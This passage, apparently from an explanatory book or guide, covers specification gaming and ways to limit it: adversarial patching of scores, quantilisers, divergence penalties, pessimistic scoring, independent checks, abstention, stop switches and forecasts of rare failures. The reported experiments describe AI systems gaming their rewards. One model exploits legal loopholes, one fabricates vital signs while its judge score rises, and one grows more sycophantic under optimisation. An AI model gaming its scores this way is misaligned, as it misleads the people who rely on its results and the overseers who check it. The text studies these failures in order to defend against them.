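The case against patching, which Marklund and colleagues made about the power grid, is that designers can usually fix a failure they know about, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest instead that designers keep updating the score while the system works, and that the system ask about outcomes it is unsure of.

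Experiments show new failures replacing old ones. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), an automated adversary looks for bad answers that score well under a written marking scheme, and another step rewrites the scheme. After the first repair, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases (84 per cent). A second round patched those exploits too, and repeated repair raised the final system's accuracy from 50.6 to 53.3 per cent. In a separate count of 2,796 tasks whose schemes the adversary had beaten, repair raised the share on which the honest answer scored highest from 0.1 to 33 per cent, which still left two-thirds on which it did not.

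Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated sets of rules, 32 of them based on real regulations with loopholes that the authorities later closed. They removed the historical fixes and trained a language model to get the best result under the rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. Each time the model exploited one, the software added a patch to the rules, and any later plan that violated a patch earned nothing. In the historical cases, the trained model rediscovered 61 per cent of the loopholes that the real fixes had closed. Without training, the same model found 43 per cent when given the same growing list of patches.

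The process never settled down, because patches often closed one version of a loophole but left the underlying weakness, and further training led to subtler versions. The set-up encouraged this by giving extra reward for any plan that beat the best result so far. Another language model predicted each plan's effect on the simulated society. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what intensive optimisation can do than of how often models would exploit real laws.

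These findings are compatible, because patching works well when the system has few ways to act and software can check the result exactly, but badly when the rules are in ordinary language and almost any plan is allowed. Developers can tell which case applies by attacking the system again after each round of patches and measuring the share of cases that fail in a new way. If that share is still 84 per cent, most of the patching remains to be done.

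How much harm each failure does before it is found matters just as much. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports on people using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs by repeatedly modifying code. In one case, AlphaEvolve created a new kind of list and redefined its "length". A critic program warned users about common loopholes, but new ones kept appearing, and users often stopped a run, corrected the scoring and started again. This took a lot of effort, but each failure did no harm beyond a wasted run. When the stakes are severe, patching failures as they appear is sensible only if they appear in testing, where nobody gets hurt.

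### Which repair fits which gap

The table matches each repair to the fault it can correct, but it leaves out two faults. When a score treats all errors as equally serious, the remedy is the unequal-cost threshold. A system that learned the wrong goal from a correct score needs training on cases where that goal and the intended one lead to different actions, for example by minimax regret.

| What the checks found | Repair | What it needs | When it fails |
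|---|---|---|---|
| The data have no failures, or show only one action in each situation | Stage failures, verify them and add them | A safe place to fail | The next failure is of a kind nobody staged |
| The data contain large losses, but the average hides them | Minimise CVaR, with extreme value theory if large losses are scarce | Smaller losses with the same causes as the large ones | The worst loss has a separate cause, or the score doesn't count it as a loss |
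| The score works in familiar cases, but nobody designed it for the new ones | Infer the possible true objectives and plan for the worst | A designer whose score led to good behaviour in training | The score was already wrong in training |
| Somebody has found a specific loophole | Patch the score or, better, the surroundings | A first failure that does little harm | New loopholes appear as fast as people close the old ones |

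Whoever makes a repair should test the whole system again, not only the part they changed. The kitchen robot got worse at opening drawers even though its model had improved at recognising failures.

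## Limit the search and decide whether to act on the answer

Repairs leave an unknown number of errors behind, so Cross and colleagues argue for designs that limit how hard a system optimises, instead of relying on training alone. But a limited search misses some good answers, and someone still has to decide whether to act on the answer it returns.

### Choose at random from the best of a trusted set

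A quantiliser starts from a trusted set of actions, such as those competent people would take, each weighted by how often they would take it. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top share *q*. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the idea in a paper for a 2016 workshop. At *q* = 1 the system imitates the trusted set, and as *q* shrinks it comes closer to choosing the highest-scoring action in the set.

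The attraction is a limit on harm. Suppose the trusted set contains action *a* with probability *T*(*a*). The quantiliser drops everything below its cut-off and rescales the rest to add up to one, so no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely:

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *T*(*a*) / *q*.

Multiplying both sides by the harm each action does, which is never negative, and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm of the trusted set.

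The expected harm from a 0.1-quantiliser is therefore at most ten times that of the trusted set, even if nobody has thought of that kind of harm.

In the example of 1,000 plans, one scored 20 but was worth −100, and the other 999 had correct scores between 0 and 10. If the trusted set contains all 1,000 plans, each equally likely, quantilisers give these results.

| *q* | Plans it chooses from | Chance of the bad plan | Average true value |
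|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1% | 8.4 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10% | −1.0 |
| 0.001 (full maximisation) | 1 | 100% | −100 |

The best choice of *q* is about 0.15, which averages 8.5. Below about 0.02, the quantiliser does worse than picking a plan at random. But only someone who knew about the bad plan could work out these figures. Anyone else has to choose *q* by deciding how much more harm they would accept than the trusted set would bring.

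Keeping the best of *n* random draws has a similar limit, because it makes no plan more than *n* times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw. With ten draws the limit is the same as for the 0.1-quantiliser, but the average true value was only 8.0. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that Taylor proved quantilisers are optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

The bound is a multiple of the harm from the trusted set itself, so someone has to know how large that harm is. By the rule of three, 3,000 trusted actions without a disaster are still consistent with a disaster rate of 1 in 1,000, which a 0.1-quantiliser could raise to 1 in 100.

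The derivation also assumes that whatever the score leaves out can only do harm. Suppose a tenth of the trusted actions each do 1,000 units of hidden harm and another tenth each bring 1,000 units of hidden benefit. The harms and benefits cancel out on average, but if the harmful actions have the highest scores, a 0.1-quantiliser does 1,000 units of hidden harm every time. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that if hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If hidden harms have a known limit but hidden benefits don't, either imitation or full maximisation has a better guarantee than a quantiliser.

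Carey also tried quantilisers in three games with misleading scores. A car scored by being far to the right instead of by reaching the finish, a hopping robot scored by leaning forward, and a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilisers imitated the highest-scoring human games and beat full maximisation in all three tasks. Compared with imitating all the human games, they did substantially better in the hopping task, with *q* = 0.01, but somewhat worse in the other two. The guarantee applied only in pinball.

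MIRI warns that quantilisers do badly when they make many decisions in a row. Suppose a disaster takes ten steps, each of which people would take one time in ten. People would complete all ten about once in 10 billion attempts. If those steps have the highest scores, a 0.1-quantiliser that chooses one step at a time completes all ten on every attempt. Ranking whole plans instead of single steps restores the bound, but requires a trusted set of whole plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences, using a standard model of step-by-step decisions called a Markov decision process (MDP), under an assumption about the independence of costs.

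### Stay close to a trusted policy, or stop early

A more common safeguard is to subtract a penalty for distance from a trusted policy:

score − *λ* × distance,

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Developers usually measure the distance by KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which squares the change in each action's probability, divides it by the original probability and adds up the results. The two can disagree sharply. Raising an action from 25 to 50 per cent costs 0.14 in KL divergence and 0.33 in χ². Raising another from one in a million to one in a hundred costs only 0.08 in KL divergence but 100 in χ². If the rare action is the dangerous one, only the χ² penalty does much to discourage it.

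Laidlaw and colleagues prove that such a penalty can guarantee an improvement. Let *r* be the correlation between the score and the true objective under the trusted policy, and measure both gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ [score gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)] / *r*.

At the railway junction, *r* was 0.89. With moderate pressure (*k* = 10), χ² is 1.5 and the formula guarantees an average human value of at least 0.77. The actual average was 0.81. At *k* = 50, χ² is 66 and the guarantee falls to 0.13, close to the actual 0.16. Anyone using the formula would therefore have warning of the collapse before measuring it. But the formula covers only the average, so it doesn't reveal the extra collisions at *k* = 10.

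The same researchers argue for comparing the situations a system ends up in rather than its individual actions, since a slight change in steering can put a car in a ditch. Comparing situations worked better in all their test environments. In some, it was hard to find a penalty on actions that was strong enough to prevent reward hacking but weak enough to allow much improvement.

Distance penalties can fail. Kwa and colleagues expect that in the heavy-tailed case, even a fixed cap on KL divergence would leave the true value roughly where it started. Limiting the score of each answer prevents that failure, but it doesn't limit the losses an answer can cause. A penalty can also fail when the trusted policy is a learned imitation of a person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a KL penalty towards a Bayesian prediction of a trusted policy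 becomes unreliable for an advanced agent. The predictor must give some probability to strange behaviour in situations it has never seen, so the penalty for behaving strangely there can be small. The researchers thought the systems of 2024 were too weak to show this failure exactly, but an experiment on a language model suggested that it could matter in practice.

A penalty can also block improvement. In experiments from *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a KL penalty helped a great deal when a language model was trained against an ordinary reward model. When the reward model was designed to underrate doubtful answers, the language model did better without the penalty. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) found that a penalty can even prevent learning. If the trusted policy almost always chooses the same action in a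 given situation, the penalty for any departure is enormous, even when that policy achieves only 60 per cent of the best possible performance.

Early stopping is cruder, since it gives up whatever further training would have gained. It also needs a signal other than the score, because Goldilocks' law, the theorem of Marklund and colleagues, doesn't specify when to stop. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, trained a model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, using an automatic judge of completeness that they had first corrected on a few ordinary notes. The judge's score kept rising with more training, so it gave no reason to stop. But after 128 updates, 19.8 per cent of notes contained three or more invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned, compared with 1.6 per cent before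 training.

Restricting training updates may delay reward hacking. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) limited updates to directions taken from a clean reference. On mathematical problems, models then began to exploit shortcuts later, and their performance held up better.

### Score unfamiliar options pessimistically

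Offline reinforcement learning trains a system on a fixed record, without letting it try anything new. If the system overrates an action that the record barely covers, no later experience corrects the mistake. The usual remedy is to score each action by a cautious estimate:

pessimistic score = estimated value − *λ* × uncertainty.

Suppose a record contains 400 uses of treatment A, with an average benefit of 5, and four uses of treatment B, with an average of 8. If individual results have a standard deviation of 6, the standard errors of these averages are 0.3 and 3. Subtracting two standard errors from each average gives 4.4 for A and 2 for B, so the system chooses A. If B's true average benefit is 8, this caution reduces the average benefit to patients by 3.

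Pessimism helps only if the uncertainty estimate reflects what is missing from the data. Plan B earned exactly 2 on each of 1,000 clean days, so its results didn't vary and its pessimistic score would still be 2. Pessimism also doesn't correct a score that is wrong in familiar cases, such as spending used as a measure of illness.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, applied the idea to choosing the best of many answers from a small language model. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal description of typical answers. This network predicts poorly for unusual answers, so they penalised those answers by subtracting its error from the score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The second column uses the number of candidates that worked best, so it shows the most that early stopping could have achieved.

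| Test | Score alone, best number | Score alone, 512 candidates | Score with caution, 512 | Caution alone, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| Harder mathematics | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| Mixed reasoning | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Caution prevented most of the decline on school mathematics, the only subject on which the second network had trained. In the two harder tests, the reward model was so poor that ignoring it worked best. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the cautious method selected a correct answer in the required format over a longer, wrong answer that lacked it, so some of the gain may come from the format alone. A method that favours familiar answers will also reject some correct answers that are unusual.

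### Five questions to answer in order

Once the search has returned an answer, the decision depends on five questions:

1. Does a measure that the optimiser never saw agree with the score?
2. Can people undo the act, and can they do so in time?
3. What is the largest possible loss?
4. Can the system abstain?
5. Who can stop it?

Asking the questions in this order saves work. If an independent measure shows that the plan is bad, the other questions don't need answers, and if people can easily undo the action, the others matter much less.

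### Find a measure the optimiser never saw

A second check is useful only if it catches bad plans that the first one misses. Suppose each check misses 10 per cent of bad plans. If their misses are independent, 1 per cent of bad plans get past both. If both checks come from the same data, the second might miss nine-tenths of what the first missed, and 9 per cent would get past both. The search makes this worse by favouring plans that exploit the first check, so the bad plans that reach the second check are mostly ones that the shared data can't show to be bad.

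Extra labels have the same weakness if they cover only typical outputs. In another experiment by Dandapanthula and colleagues, a model answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and a judge rewarded agreement with the user. Optimising against the judge raised the rate at which the model agreed with the wrong answer from 3.1 to 37.7 per cent. The researchers then used 256 labels to correct the judge. When they chose the answers to label from the model's ordinary outputs, 97 per cent of those answers were correct and revealed little about the judge's fault. The error rate after optimisation stayed above 33 per cent.

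They also tried "envelope sampling", which favours answers that optimisation might make common if the judge were somewhat different. About half of the answers it drew were wrong, and the error rate fell to 2.1 per cent. With the clinical notes, eight labelled examples chosen this way kept the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs at 1.0 per cent. The researchers used another language model as the standard of quality for the notes, so physicians might judge them differently. But the experiments suggest that a checker should examine the answers the optimiser is likely to choose, using a source of truth outside the original score.

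In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) distinguishes failures that an available but unused check would catch from those that cannot be detected from the available signals, however they are analysed, and so need a different kind of measurement. In one case, a bug in a widely used training library miscalculated the updates while every training curve looked normal. A contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification. Bajaj also cites the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system, whose faulty figures led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters. The audits used the system's own output as their standard of truth, so they could not show that it was wrong. Of the 36 verifiable public incidents that Bajaj classified, 53 per cent had produced no warning, although the collection is small and was assembled by one person.

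An independent measure loses its independence through repeated use. If a check wrongly passes 5 per cent of bad plans and developers submit 20 bad plans, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. Developers should therefore keep one measure for the final decision and not repeatedly revise a plan to get it to pass that measure.

### Prepare for the answer to be wrong

An act is reversible in practice only if

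time to notice + time to reverse < time until the damage is permanent.

A company can restore a deleted database from a backup, but only if the backup works and someone notices the deletion before the system overwrites the backup. Reversals are worth rehearsing because people often discover during the first real attempt that a step is missing. Horizon's figures were easy to correct in principle, but the errors went undetected for years, and by then courts had convicted people.

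The largest possible loss means the largest that nobody can rule out, which may be far larger than any in the records. If nobody could recover from the loss, how often people take the risk also matters. Someone who accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance of ruin 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of being ruined. Limiting the loss in advance can make a strong search acceptable. A shop that uses an optimiser to set prices can restrict it to one product and a maximum loss of £500, then put no limit on how hard it searches.

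A system that can abstain hands difficult cases to a person. It should do so when

chance of error × loss from an error > cost of handing the case over.

If a review costs £50 and an error costs £10,000, a review is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 0.5 per cent. The system's own estimate of that chance is least reliable in unfamiliar cases, so developers can also make it abstain when an input is far from the training data or when separately trained copies disagree. A system that abstains too often is useless, and if the score doesn't penalise abstaining, optimisation may favour systems that never answer. Abstaining also requires a safe alternative. A program that recommends treatments can leave the decision to a doctor, but an autopilot has to keep control of the aircraft until a pilot takes over.

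Finally, a named person needs the authority to stop the system and a switch that doesn't depend on the system to work. If the damage takes two minutes and the engineer on call takes 20 to log in, nobody can stop it. The person also shouldn't lose a bonus for using the switch, or they may wait for evidence that arrives too late.

### Forecast failures too rare to observe

A test without failures may still contain near misses. In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues published a method for using them to forecast rarer failures. It gives each test input a risk score, such as a rescaled probability that the model will produce a harmful reply. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of inputs above a given score often falls in a straight line as the score rises, and extending that line gives a forecast of the worst score in a much larger set. If one input in 100 scores above 2 and one in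 1,000 scores above 3, the forecast is that one in a million will score above 6.

The forecast can be far too low if real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried it on toxic prompts from real users and found that it underestimated the worst case for all eleven language models. If scores on common inputs carry little information about rare ones, a better forecasting formula can't help, so they change the model instead:

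1. They split a large set of inputs at random into a small test part and a much larger part that stands in for real use.
2. They fit the line to the highest scores in the test part and compare its forecast with the highest scores in the larger part.
3. They adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error, using only the parts of the adjustment that would lower a risk score.

The restriction in the last step matters because a model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a run without it, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a failure rose from about 11 per cent to over 50 per cent.

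In their main experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret. The test part had 44 prompts and usually contained none of the rare, most dangerous kind, while the larger part had 891 and usually contained some. On new passwords, the new training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training, which only lowers the risk scores, and a mathematical correction of the forecast each cut it by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training made the worst leaks far less likely. In a second experiment, where an agent crossed a grid with traps, the new training cut the error by a factor of 14 and ordinary training by 15. After the researchers corrected both forecasts, the factors were 52 for the new training and 26 for ordinary training.

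These experiments forecast to only about 20 times the size of the test, whereas a developer might need to forecast from a million test prompts to ten billion uses. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and both main tasks were artificial. In early runs on the toxic prompts, training ruined the model's ordinary replies. A gentler version of the training preserved them but reduced the squared error only about threefold. The method also needs a large sample of the inputs expected in use, so it can't prepare a model for a kind of failure that nobody can sample.

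A model could also learn to fail in ways the risk score doesn't measure. The score in the password experiment covered only the first token of each reply, so Schwarzer and Niekum examined 8,064 longer replies. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none. Anyone using this method needs a similar check that isn't used in training.

### A full decision: how high to fill a reservoir

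Imagine a company that runs a hydroelectric dam above a town and uses an optimiser to compare 10,000 ways of operating the reservoir. The winning plan would earn £3 million a year more than the current rules by keeping the water up to 6 metres higher in the wet season. In 3,000 simulated years, the water never flows over the dam. If it did, the dam could fail and destroy the town. The company puts that loss at £10 billion for the calculation, although no sum would make up for the deaths.

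On average, the plan's £3 million annual gain outweighs the risk of a £10 billion loss only if the plan adds less than a 3-in-10,000 chance of failure each year. The clean test doesn't rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, which would mean an expected loss of £10 million a year. The test is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the optimiser used the same simulator to choose the plan.

The company therefore asks a hydrologist to run the winning plan through a second model, based on flood deposits and written records much older than the river gauges. There is no overflow in 20,000 simulated years, which puts the upper limit on the yearly risk at 1.5 in 10,000. Each year's peak water level also shows how close the plan came to an overflow, and extending the line through the highest peaks gives an even lower risk. At the upper limit, the expected loss is £1.5 million a year, half the gain, so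 someone who considered only averages would now go ahead.

But the gates can lower the water by only 1 metre a day, and forecasters can give only three days' warning of a dangerous storm. Removing the extra 6 metres would take six days, so nobody could undo the plan in time, and the worst possible outcome is the loss of the town. The controller can abstain by returning to the present rules, and an engineer can open the gates by hand, but neither can lower the water any faster.

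The company could instead raise the water by 2 metres and earn perhaps £1 million more a year. The engineer could release that much water in two days, with a day to spare. As long as the warnings and gates work, the water would be at the level it would have had without the increase when each storm arrived. The company can test the warnings by comparing old forecasts with the storms that followed, and the gates by lowering the reservoir for practice.

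| Decision | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Go ahead with 6 metres | The second model still shows no overflow, and new gates remove all 6 metres within two days in a rehearsal, without using the controller |
| Go ahead with 2 metres | The existing gates remove 2 metres within two days in a rehearsal, and forecasters gave at least three days' warning of every dangerous storm on record |
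| Keep the present rules | Dangerous storms have arrived with less than two days' warning, or only the controller can open the gates |

If the rehearsal and the storm records are satisfactory, the company should raise the water by 2 metres and refuse the other 4 metres for now. Refusing them costs about £2 million a year, and the company can reconsider whenever it has faster gates or earlier warnings.
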